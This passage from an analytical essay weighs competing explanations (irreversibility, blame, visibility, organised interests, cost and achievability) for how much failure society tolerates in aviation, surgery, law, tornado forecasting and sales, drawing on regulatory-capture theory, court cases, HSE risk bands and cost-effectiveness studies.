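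One dry evening could not prove such a forecast wrong. Most weather models, including the leading European one, had also predicted widespread rain in central Hungary. Sixteen of the service's department heads said that officials had been pressuring them since the day before and had ignored the uncertainty in any forecast.

The Hungarian forecasters were dismissed over one error, while American forecasters issue about 2,000 false tornado warnings a year and keep their jobs. This contrast supports the visibility half of the view. The case doesn't support the dread half, because the error only postponed the display. Politics explains the dismissals at least as well as visibility does. More than 140,000 people had signed a petition against the display, the government's own task force had decided to postpone it, and pro-government media blamed the forecasters. The dismissals also set no limit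 on how often Hungarian forecasters may be wrong in future.

### Whether visibility sets the limit or only the timing

The Colgan crash determined when Congress acted, but not how strict the new rule was. Captains already needed 1,500 hours, and Congress extended that requirement to first officers. The 2013 survey also suggests that visibility doesn't set the error rate people tolerate, since respondents asked for a larger improvement in surgery, where deaths are less noticeable, than in airlines.

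Timing can still determine the limit in the long run if rules tighten after each disaster and seldom loosen. Suppose every crash that makes the headlines leads to a rule that removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and no rule is repealed. After 20 such crashes, the risk is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, of what it was, although nobody chose that figure. In a profession whose failures never make the headlines, this process wouldn't reduce the risk. The same process could also make airlines safer than people would ask for, which the survey respondents seemed to think they were.

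The 1,500-hour rule has proved hard to loosen. In 2022, the FAA refused to let Republic Airways hire graduates of its own training programme with 750 hours. Bryan Bedford, who used to run Republic and now heads the FAA, told the Senate in December 2025 that he supported the rule. But nobody has shown that it prevents crashes, so it may have made hiring stricter without making flying safer.

Disasters do not always lead to more caution. In the year after the Joplin tornado, the US weather service appeared to become more concerned with avoiding false alarms.

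## The view that organised interests set the standard

Pilots' unions defend the 1,500-hour rule, which makes their members scarcer, and some regional airlines want exceptions to it. Contests like this may decide how much failure society tolerates in every profession. On this view, the limit depends on which group organises best to influence it, usually the profession itself.

This view would explain a gap between what people want and the rules they live under. Americans surveyed in 2013 wanted surgery to be about three times safer, but no US regulator caps the rate at which surgical patients suffer harm. That could be because surgeons have far more influence over the rules than patients do.

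### How a small group outbids a large one

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler treated the government's power to compel people as a resource that industries compete to use. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, though the phrase does not appear in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

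The argument begins with how little each member of the public has at stake. Suppose a weaker safety rule would save each of 10,000 surgeons $1,000 a year and cost each of 40 million people 50 cents. The public would lose $20 million, twice what the surgeons would gain. But every surgeon has a reason to pay $200 to an association that lobbies for the rule, which would raise $2 million, while hardly anyone else would spend an evening studying the rule to save 50 cents.

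Elections don't correct this, because people vote rarely and on every issue at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries gives all ten a reason to fund a rival, and gains little from voters who never heard of the favours. Parties need votes and money, and an organised group can supply both. A large group can be at a disadvantage, because its members benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they paid for it. Stigler got the idea that compact groups overcome this problem more easily from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

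In 1976, Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, added that an industry rarely gets everything it wants. In his model, a politician seeks support from both the industry and the public, and stops granting the industry favours when the next one would lose as much support as it gained.

The same reasoning applies to errors. Suppose an error rate of *e* per cent costs patients $4*e* million a year, and keeping it there costs the profession $100/*e* million. The total is lowest at 5%, where each side bears $20 million. If the profession is organised well enough that politicians give each of its dollars four times the weight of a patient's, they will minimise 4*e* + 400/*e* and choose 10%. Lobbying doubles the tolerated rate, but patients' losses still limit it, and a scandal that gives those losses more weight will bring the rate back down.

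Stigler's best evidence came from the limits that every American state put on the size and weight of lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Wear on the roads cannot explain the difference. Across the country, weight limits were lower where railway journeys were shorter, which is where lorries took the most business. But limits were higher in states with better roads, so the public interest had some effect too.

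### Custom as the legal standard in medicine

A profession can also set its own limit without lobbying, if courts treat its usual practice as the legal standard. Most industries don't have this privilege. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds the evening before, but neither tug had a working radio. Only one shipping line supplied radios to its tugs, so the owner was no more careless than most of its competitors.

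In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit nevertheless held the tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a useful device, and that it "never may set its own tests". He also noted that the tug business had no settled custom on radios, so he did not have to reject one to decide the case.

American courts have traditionally treated doctors differently. A doctor who did what competent colleagues usually did was not negligent. Under that rule, if nine surgeons in ten skip a safety check, a surgeon who skips it has met the standard, no matter how many patients this harms.

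Jurors' lack of expertise, the usual defence of this rule, doesn't explain why it applies to medicine and not to aircraft design. Jurors know little about aircraft design either, but an aircraft maker cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors use the same design. Judges wrote the rule, so it is weak evidence for a theory about politicians and campaign money.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The court relied partly on *The T.J. Hooper*. The next year, the state legislature passed a law intended to restore professional custom as the standard, though the court later read the law narrowly.

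The privilege is now weakening. In 2024, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law influence courts, approved a new standard for medical negligence. Under it, customary practice informs the standard of care but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, explain that juries will sometimes be able to override custom and that courts may rely on evidence-based guidelines. They expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Doctors' own societies also write many of the guidelines that courts may use instead.

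### Caps on damages

Doctors have also openly lobbied to limit what negligence costs them. In the mid-1970s, insurers sharply raised malpractice premiums, and doctors in California stopped non-emergency work in protest. In 1975, the state capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000. The cap did not apply to medical bills or lost earnings, so a surgeon who left a young executive unable to work could still owe millions. But the family of a retired woman who died had few lost earnings to claim, so the cap applied to most of what they could recover. About half the states now have a similar cap.

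California did not adjust its cap for inflation, which had cut the cap's value by about four-fifths by 2022. In 2014, voters rejected a measure that would have raised the cap and required hospitals to test doctors for drugs. Doctors' groups and insurers had heavily outspent the measure's supporters. The legislature raised the cap in 2022, after doctors and insurers reached a compromise with trial lawyers to avoid another ballot. Trial lawyers are also well organised, and they usually take a share of the damages. The new limit was therefore a deal between lobbies, in which patients were not separately represented.

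Caps on damages may affect how often doctors make mistakes as well as what they pay for them. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied hospitals in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable harm gradually became more common there compared with states without new caps.

### Immunity for prosecutors

Prosecutors have more protection than doctors. In the early 1960s, a Los Angeles jury sentenced Paul Imbler to death for killing a shopkeeper, largely on the word of a passer-by. After the trial, the prosecutor, Richard Pachtman, found new witnesses who supported Imbler's alibi. He also found reasons to doubt the passer-by, and he told the governor about both. A federal court later found that the state had used misleading or false testimony and that the police had suppressed evidence. Imbler went free and sued Pachtman and several police officers, demanding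 $2.7 million from each.

In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody can sue prosecutors for damages over bringing a case or how they present it in court, even if they act dishonestly. The justices feared that resentful defendants would sue constantly and that honest prosecutors would avoid calling witnesses whose evidence was relevant but open to doubt. They also thought judges might hesitate to overturn a conviction if doing so could expose the prosecutor to damages. They acknowledged that the rule leaves "the genuinely wronged defendant" without compensation from the prosecutor. The rule does not protect prosecutors from criminal charges or professional discipline.

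Those remaining penalties are rare. The Center for Public Integrity (2003), a non-profit news organisation, reported that most prosecutors' offices and state disciplinary agencies seldom punish misconduct in court. Boston University's *The Idiosyncrasies of Imbler* (2024) lists conduct for which courts have granted immunity, such as presenting fabricated evidence and withholding evidence of innocence in a death penalty case. It also accuses Pachtman of hiding the alibi evidence, but by the Court's account he found and reported it.

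Three justices agreed that Imbler should lose but objected to immunity for prosecutors who withhold evidence. Justice White reasoned that the immunity exists to encourage prosecutors to bring information before the court, and that protecting those who conceal it would do the opposite.

Lobbying probably doesn't explain this immunity. The National District Attorneys Association filed a brief in the case, but state courts had been granting similar protection since an Indiana decision in 1896, and Supreme Court justices have no election campaigns to fund. More likely, judges, who have absolute immunity for their own decisions, found it natural to extend the same protection to colleagues in the courtroom. They did not extend it to lawyers in general, whose clients can sue them for malpractice.

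### What licensing does to prices and quality

About 20% of American workers need a government licence to do their job, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. Stigler expected any occupation with enough political power to seek control over who may enter it. To test this, he looked at when each state began to license eleven occupations, including barbers, dentists and lawyers. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he called the results "not robust".

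*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) later examined whether customers gain from licensing by comparing states that license an occupation with states that don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers were willing to pay more for a licensed worker, but this offset only 80% of the increase in prices. If licensing adds $10 to a bill, the customer values the service about $8 more and is about $2 worse off. Licensing destroyed about 12% of the value that the occupation created for workers and customers, and workers bore 70% of the loss.

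These figures don't measure errors. Customers may pay more because licensed workers make fewer mistakes, or only because a licence reassures them. The figures also provide little evidence about surgeons and lawyers, who need a licence in every state. The law professor Allensworth (2017) calls the effects of licensing on quality "dubious" in *Foxes at the Henhouse*. But licensing can save lives when unskilled work is deadly. A study of American midwives between 1900 and 1940 found that licensing laws cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

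### Leniency for insiders and strictness for rivals

Professions lobby to loosen some rules and tighten others, depending on who bears the burden. Rules on how members must work burden the members, so they have reason to weaken them. Tougher entry requirements burden newcomers but usually exempt people who already have a licence, and they let existing members charge more.

Over 30 years, Tennessee's board for alcohol and drug counsellors raised the supervised practice it requires from an original 1,500 hours to 6,000, or about three years of full-time work, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. After dentists in North Carolina complained that other businesses were whitening teeth too cheaply, the state dental board sent those businesses threatening letters and encouraged shopping centres to evict them, SCOTUSblog reports. Six of the board's eight members were licensed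 dentists, according to the FTC, the federal competition agency that took action against it. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation is not exempt from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

The same kind of board can be lenient once someone has joined the profession. Allensworth and Gallagher (2024), in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, found that medical professionals hold a majority on the boards that regulate doctors in every state except Rhode Island. They studied five years of decisions by Tennessee's board and found that it often let doctors keep practising after serious misconduct, such as trading drugs for sex or selling forged prescriptions. They also cite a newspaper investigation that found two-thirds of the doctors disciplined for sexual misconduct in Georgia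 could remain in practice.

Strict entry rules are poor evidence that society tolerates few errors in a profession. A surgeon may train for more than ten years to qualify and then face little risk of losing their licence, however many patients suffer avoidable harm.

### Airlines, salespeople and whether anyone can test the view

Airlines and aircraft makers are rich and well organised, yet they work under some of the strictest safety rules in any industry. Salespeople face few rules, even though they have no strong professional body. A simple version of the interest-group view predicts the opposite in both cases.

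One reply is that airlines profit from strict rules because passengers who are afraid to fly won't buy tickets from anyone. Suppose there are ten equal airlines, and a crash by any of them costs each one $100 million in lost bookings. A training programme costs an airline $5 million a year and makes a crash by that airline two percentage points less likely. An airline that adopts the programme alone saves 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, which is less than the programme costs. If all ten adopt it, each saves $20 million. Every airline should therefore welcome a rule that requires all ten to adopt it.

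The reply is plausible, but it implies that airlines would want strict rules only because passengers are afraid. Lobbying would then be a way for dread and visibility to influence the rules, rather than a rival explanation for them. If the reply is right, we would also expect manufacturers to seek leniency where passengers can't see what is happening, and Boeing's history fits that well. The FAA had long allowed Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification work on its aircraft. In October 2018, after lobbying by manufacturers, Congress expanded this practice. Two 737 MAX crashes, the first of them later that month, killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules again.

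The history of airline regulation fits the theory less well. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938, which was the kind of protection he expected. But in 1978, Congress voted to end the board's control over routes and fares, although most of the large airlines had opposed this.

For sales, the reply is that the employers do the lobbying. When Congress created a consumer finance regulator in 2010, for example, American car dealers won an exemption for most of their lending business. Many states also bar carmakers from selling directly to the public, which protects dealers from competition. The theory predicts this pattern of leniency for insiders and strictness for rivals. But most selling would be lightly regulated even without a lobby, because a customer who buys a disappointing sofa suffers little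 harm.

Together, these replies could make the view impossible to refute, because its defenders could say that a lenient rule shows the industry won and that a strict one shows it wanted to exclude competitors or reassure customers. Stigler encouraged this by writing that rules which harm an industry are exceptional and that the same theory can explain them. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in its reasoning and evidence. Peltzman later took a less absolute position. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his argument that even a worthwhile safety rule can favour large firms. For example, big drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine works far more easily than small ones can.

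Researchers can test this view by first identifying who would gain from a rule and how well organised they are, or by seeing what happens when different people make the decisions. Britain made such a change. For about 150 years, doctors ran the General Medical Council, which licenses and disciplines the country's doctors. The council struck off Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered hundreds of his patients, only after a court had sentenced him to life imprisonment. The government then gave lay people half the seats on the council. Independent tribunals, usually made up of one doctor, one lay member and a legally qualified chair, now hear disciplinary cases.

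Allensworth and Gallagher compared two years of British decisions with those from Tennessee and found that Britain punished serious misconduct more severely, as the interest-group view predicts. But the two health systems differ in many ways, and the cases mostly concern dishonesty, drugs and sexual abuse rather than surgical mistakes. The British profession also lost control only after a highly visible scandal, so the visibility of the failure is part of the explanation.

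## The view that tolerance follows what is achievable and affordable

A profession without a lobby still usually escapes punishment for errors nobody knows how to avoid. Economists keep their jobs after failing to predict nearly every recession a year ahead, because nobody can reliably predict one that early. Even the judge who convicted the L'Aquila scientists did not expect them to have predicted the earthquake. Perhaps society accepts roughly the failure rate that good practice can achieve at a reasonable price, given what the activity is worth, and accepts fewer failures as practice improves.

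In its strongest form, the view explains tolerated error rates entirely by what is achievable and affordable, without a theory of fear or politics. Engineers have learned how to fly passengers with very few crashes, and the cost per passenger is small on a full aircraft, so passengers expect that level of safety. Cutting open a sick person carries some risk of bleeding or infection no matter how much anyone spends, so patients accept some risk. The view also predicts that limits on errors should be looser where an activity is more valuable, and should tighten when safety becomes cheaper.

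### Starr's estimates

Starr's 1969 study was an early attempt to measure this trade-off. He expressed risk as deaths per person for each hour of exposure, put a dollar value on the benefit to each person, and compared the two for activities that Americans already took part in. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list three results:

- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
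- The acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much can be eight times as dangerous.
- The death rate from disease seems to serve as a yardstick. As driving became almost universal, its risk levelled off near that rate.

Otway and Cohen then reworked Starr's data and got very different numbers. Part of his evidence for the cube was that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their hourly wage. But miners would earn something even if the work were safe. After subtracting $2 an hour for ordinary labour, Otway and Cohen found that risk rose in a nearly straight line with the extra pay.

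The comparison of whole activities also held up poorly. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit instead of the third. Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: cars, airlines, electricity and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so he had placed that point arbitrarily, and without it the other three gave a power of about 6. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by 3.5 for a voluntary activity and by 64 for an involuntary one. The ratio between the two risks would therefore shrink 18-fold with each doubling until the curves crossed, instead of staying fixed at 1,000.

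The points could also move a long way depending on how benefits were valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's output to estimate at most $100, and thought neither method was clearly right. They concluded that no simple mathematical law was likely to exist, though they accepted that people do weigh the benefits they see against the drawbacks. They noted that Starr had included proper caveats, which later writers often left out.

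Surveys support Starr's general idea more than his numbers. Slovic and colleagues report that people will tolerate higher risks from activities they think highly beneficial. However, their answers also depend on familiarity, control and the potential for catastrophe, as well as on whether the risk is voluntary. People also tend to say that most current risks are too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that society has already found the right balance.

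### One failure in a billion flight hours

The best-documented case of a limit derived from past performance is the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, traces the number to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which worked it out for Concorde:

- *Start from the accident record.* In the 1960s, the authority put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours.
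- *Take the share due to systems.* It roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. The chance of a severe accident from this cause should therefore be less than one in 10 million hours.
- *Divide by the number of possible failures.* Adding up every hazard on an aircraft had proved laborious, so the authority assumed that no more than 100 system failures could be catastrophic. It split the allowance equally among them, which gave each one in a billion hours.

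The standard in this derivation is the accident rate of the 1960s divided by a thousand, and nobody asked passengers what they would accept. The last division also relies on a convenient assumption that an aircraft has 100 such possible failures. If it had 500, each exactly at the limit, the total risk would be five times the allowance.

The FAA adopted essentially the same values in 1982 and still uses them, though it says they are not goals for the accident rate. It also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A manufacturer cannot rely on a low probability estimate if experience shows that the failure can happen.

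The number fits the first half of the view, since it came from what the industry had achieved, but not the second, since it hasn't tightened in half a century. With 2025's traffic and an average flight of two hours, an allowance of one accident in 10 million hours would mean nearly eight catastrophic accidents a year from system failures alone, about as many as the fatal accidents from all causes that year. The FAA kept the old values because it considers the safety achieved with them acceptable, although it has tightened its target for airline deaths.

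Cost also helps explain why the safety target is looser for private aircraft than for airliners, which the other explanations don't account for well. Suppose a duplicate system adds $300 to the cost of each flight hour. On an airliner with 150 passengers, that is $2 each an hour, while two people in a private aircraft would pay $150 each. A regulator who weighs cost against benefit would require the system only on the airliner. This justifies a large difference between the two targets, but nobody has shown that it justifies a factor of 360.

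### Britain's three bands of risk

British regulators have written the view into their rules. After an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended published guidelines in 1986, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, issued *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The 1992 revision sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable, and an employer must reduce them even if doing so puts it out of business. Risks in the bottom band are so small that nobody has to spend more on reducing them.

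Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The employer must pay for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE chose the word "tolerable" because people live with such a risk for the sake of some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it, whereas they would take an "acceptable" risk pretty much as it is.

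| Annual risk of death | What the number limits | How HSE justified it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face | About the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept, though fishermen and some smaller groups exceed it |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the limit for workers, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
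| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear power station | An inquiry proposed it, and HSE thought it broadly achievable |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The top of the lowest band | About the risk of electrocution at home |

Most of these numbers come from risks that people already run, as in Starr's method. They are not especially strict, since a worker who faced the maximum risk every year for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job.

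The difference between old and new reactors is the strongest evidence here that cost and achievability matter. New stations should meet the benchmark of 1 in 100,000, but older ones need not if their operators make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. An accident would be just as permanent, traceable and frightening at an old reactor as at a new one, so only the cost of rebuilding old reactors can explain the leniency. HSE thought technology was one reason standards rise, but that the most important reason was people's increasing expectations.

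The phrase "grossly disproportionate" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, set out how inspectors of hazardous chemical sites should apply the phrase. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and mentioned a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit.

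Suppose a safety valve costs £1 million and would prevent 0.2 deaths on average over the life of the plant. That benefit is valued at £330,000, so the valve costs about three times its benefit. An operator whose plant is close to the intolerable band would have to fit the valve, while one near the bottom band could probably refuse. Fear affects the limits even in this cost-based system, since the same guidance repeats HSE's principle that society's concern about a hazard often matters far more than individual risk in deciding whether it is unacceptable.

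### The Hand formula

American negligence law uses a similar calculation, but without the margin for safety. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a tug's crew moved mooring lines in New York harbour, and the barge *Anna C* broke loose and sank with its flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand, who in *The T.J. Hooper* had refused to let tug owners set their own standard, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for the attendant's absence.

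Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the injury *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *PL*.

If an attendant costs $30 a day and would prevent a one in 1,000 daily chance of a $50,000 loss, *PL* is $50 a day and the owner should pay him. If the chance were one in 10,000, *PL* would be $5, and the owner could leave the barge unattended without being negligent. Some barges would still sink, and the law would tolerate those losses. The ALARP test multiplies *PL* by a factor that may be as high as 10 for a serious risk, so a British employer might have to pay for precautions that an American court would not require.

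Juries seldom see the formula, and courts often judge reasonableness without numbers. In malpractice cases, American courts traditionally relied on professional custom, so a surgeon could be careless by Hand's test and still meet the legal standard.

Some lawyers also reject the formula as a general account of how much safety people owe one another. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) defends feasibility standards against scholars who think the formula has no serious rival. In 1981, the US Supreme Court upheld a rule of this kind, which limited textile workers' exposure to cotton dust to the lowest feasible level. Suppose filters would cost an industry $100 million a year and save five lives, each valued at $10 million. The Hand formula would not require the filters, because they cost twice the value of the lives saved. A feasibility standard would, provided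 the industry could pay and survive. The achievable error rate can therefore be very different from the rate that is worth paying for, and anyone who holds the view has to specify which one society accepts.

### Why seven false alarms in ten can be acceptable

If seven tornado warnings in ten are false alarms, an average warning has a 30% chance of being right. By the threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*), issuing it is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as much harm as a false alarm.

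A miss probably does far more harm than that. Suppose a warning sends 5,000 people to shelter for half an hour, and their time is worth $20 an hour. The warning costs $50,000, whether or not a tornado comes. If a life is valued at $10 million, warnings with a 30% chance of being right pay for themselves if they save one life for every 60 correct warnings. About 900 warnings are correct each year, so they would need to save about 15 lives a year nationwide, or fewer if we also count the injuries they prevent. Strictly, the weather service should apply this test to its least certain warnings, which are right less often than the average.

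The service also can't cut false alarms without making its warnings worse in other ways. Emergency managers and journalists told NOAA that extra false alarms were "tolerable" in return for better warnings, which is close to the bargain this view describes. But NOAA reported this in 2005 while defending a missed target, and the people it had asked were not the families who have to take shelter.

Airlines don't face quite the same tradeoff, because making an aircraft safer seldom causes some other kind of crash. Safety mainly costs them money. Forecasters who issue fewer false alarms miss more tornadoes unless their skill improves, so comparing the two error rates shows little about how seriously society takes either job.

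### Unequal prices for a year of life

If society accepted whatever error rate was achievable at a reasonable price, it would pay roughly the same price for safety everywhere. Suppose one rule costs $1 million for each year of life it saves, and another could save more years at $10,000 each. Moving $1 million from the first rule to the second would lose one year of life and gain a hundred. A society that had found the right balance by trial and error would have few opportunities like this left.

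In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent premature death in the US and adjusted them to make them comparable. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

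The National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a free-market think tank, gives an example from later work by the same group. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million for each year of life. The work covered 185 interventions, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a chapter on health priorities, reports the group's finding that moving the money to the most cost-effective interventions could double the years of life saved.

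John Graham, one of the researchers behind these results, had said that misdirected regulation amounted to the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, argued that the studies did not support this claim. In a later reply, she explained that some of the costly toxin controls might never have taken effect, in which case there was no money to redirect. She conceded that this point had been little more than speculation in her first article, because the researchers had not answered her questions.

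If she is right, the objection supports the view. A government that rejects a proposed rule costing billions for each year of life saved is behaving as the view predicts, so a list that mixes adopted and rejected measures exaggerates the inconsistency.

Defenders can also reply that people want more from a rule than years of life. Controls on toxic substances may prevent illness or protect wildlife, and they shield people who never agreed to the exposure. If people tolerate far less risk when it is involuntary, as Starr thought, they might be willing to pay 150 times as much to avoid it. But this reply relies on consent, and probably dread, which the view was supposed to leave out of its explanation.

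In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that society overreacts to unlikely but conspicuous dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about voluntary ones, such as driving and diet. They also expect society to spend too much on reducing a risk when the people exposed to it don't share the cost. Society can spend too little when those who could prevent a harm don't bear it. For example, before Medicare stopped paying for avoidable injuries, a precaution that was cheap for society could still be a poor investment for an American hospital.

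## Which explanation fits the evidence, and what each predicts for AI

Five professions are too few to tell five explanations apart, because the causes tend to occur together. An airliner crash is permanent, easy to trace and frightening, and preventing it costs each passenger little. Four of the five explanations therefore predict strict limits for airlines, so the airlines' record can't show which is right.

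### Scoring the professions

One way to see the problem is to score each profession on each factor. A score of 3 means that the explanation predicts a strict limit, and 1 means that it predicts a lenient one. The scores are rough judgements:

- *Irreversible harm.* Airlines and surgery score 3 because their serious failures kill. Law scores 2 because courts can free a prisoner but can't give back the lost years. Forecasting also scores 2, since a missed tornado can kill but false alarms, which are more common, do no lasting harm. Sales scores 1 because firms can refund money.
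- *Traceable blame.* Airlines score 3 because investigators study every crash. Tornado forecasting scores 3 because each warning proves right or wrong within the hour. Sales scores 2, since buyers can hold a seller to a specific promise but often can't judge advice. Surgery scores 1 because fewer than 2% of the patients injured by negligence in the Harvard study sued. Law scores 1 because a client has to argue the original case again to prove that the lawyer lost it.
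- *Visibility and dread.* Airlines score 3. People dread surgery about as much as flying but hear of few of its failures, so it scores 2. Forecasting scores 2 because missed tornadoes make the news. Law and sales score 1, since most wrongful convictions and bad sales never come to light.
- *Organised interests.* More power over the rules means a lower score. Airlines, surgeons and lawyers score 1. Sales scores 2, because employers lobby but sellers have no strong professional body. Forecasting scores 3, because the forecasters work for a government agency and have no comparable lobby.
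- *Achievable at acceptable cost.* Airlines score 3. Surgery and law score 2 because more checking would prevent some errors, at a price. Sales scores 2 because honest selling is cheap but usually prevents only small losses. Forecasting scores 1 because fewer false alarms mean more missed tornadoes.

The last column of the table shows how strictly society actually treats each profession. Airlines score 3 because one crash can bring new rules. Surgeons and lawyers score 2 because they need a licence and may have to pay for negligence. Forecasters and salespeople score 1 because most of their failures bring no sanction. A cross marks any score that ranks a profession above one that society treats more strictly.

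| Profession | Irreversible harm | Traceable blame | Visibility and dread | Organised interests | Achievable at acceptable cost | Actual strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Surgery | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Law | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tornado forecasting | 2 | 3 × | 2 × | 3 × | 1 | 1 |
| Sales | 1 | 2 × | 1 | 2 × | 2 | 1 |
| Pairs in the right order (of 8) | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 6 | |
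| Pairs tied | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | |

Eight of the ten pairs of professions differ in actual strictness. Irreversibility and achievability predict these differences equally well, and organised interests predict them worst. But the table tests only the simplest version of the interest-group view, in which a powerful industry always gets lenient rules.

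Changing a single score can alter the result. Judging the weather service by the tornadoes it misses would raise its irreversibility score to 3, and the irreversibility explanation would then get only four pairs right and one wrong.

Combining the explanations doesn't help either, because five adjustable weights can fit five professions perfectly. Multiplying the columns by 1.25, 1, −1.25, −0.75 and 0.25 and adding the results reproduces every profession's strictness exactly. Taken literally, the negative weight on visibility and dread would mean that society is more lenient towards failures that frighten people.

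### Comparisons that hold most factors fixed

Comparing similar activities is more informative. Private and airline flying have the same regulator and the same worst outcome, and investigators look into fatal crashes in both, so irreversibility and traceability explain little of the 360-fold gap between their US safety targets. Publicity, cost, consent and influence all differ between the two, so they remain possible explanations.

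A simple model gives an idea of how much cost could explain. Suppose an aircraft that spends $*X* an hour on safety exposes each person on board to a risk of *k*/*X*. If it carries *n* people and society values each life at *V*, the spending and the expected deaths together cost

*X* + *nVk*/*X*,

which is lowest when *X* = √(*nVk*). Each person's risk is then √(*k*/(*nV*)), so going from two people to 150 divides the best level of risk by √75, or about 9. The factor would be larger if risk fell more steeply with spending, but it would stay below 75, the ratio of the numbers on board. Something else must then account for a factor of between 5 and 40. The model assumes that a dollar buys as much safety in a small aircraft as in an airliner, and the gap left to explain would be smaller if it buys less.

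Public demand is unlikely to fill that gap, since the Americans surveyed in 2013 wanted private flying, not airlines, to be safer.

Never events and ordinary complications happen to the same patients in the same hospitals, but only never events, which are much easier to trace, have a limit of zero. This supports the blame explanation. If irreversibility set the limit, it would often be stricter for ordinary complications, since bleeding can kill while a nerve block in the wrong place usually wears off. The comparison doesn't separate traceability from preventability, but many ordinary complications are also preventable and have no such limit, so preventability alone is not enough to produce a strict rule.

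The standard of proof is the same in capital and minor criminal cases, even though mistakes in capital cases are more permanent. If irreversibility determined the error rate society tolerates, capital cases would require stronger proof. The comparison is loose, because capital cases also involve worse crimes and get more publicity.

Following the same prisoner before and after leaving death row gives a tighter comparison, because the crime and the verdict stay the same. Lawyers and courts search less hard for mistakes after the move, as the irreversibility explanation predicts, but they may be responding to the execution deadline as much as to the finality of death.

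None of the five explanations includes consent, though consent may be why society lets private pilots take large risks. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman (2019) asked 3,000 people to compare 100 deadly risks in pairs, on nine dimensions that included how many people each kills and how unfair it is to its victims. He found that judgements about matters such as fairness affect what Americans want from government more than death tolls do.

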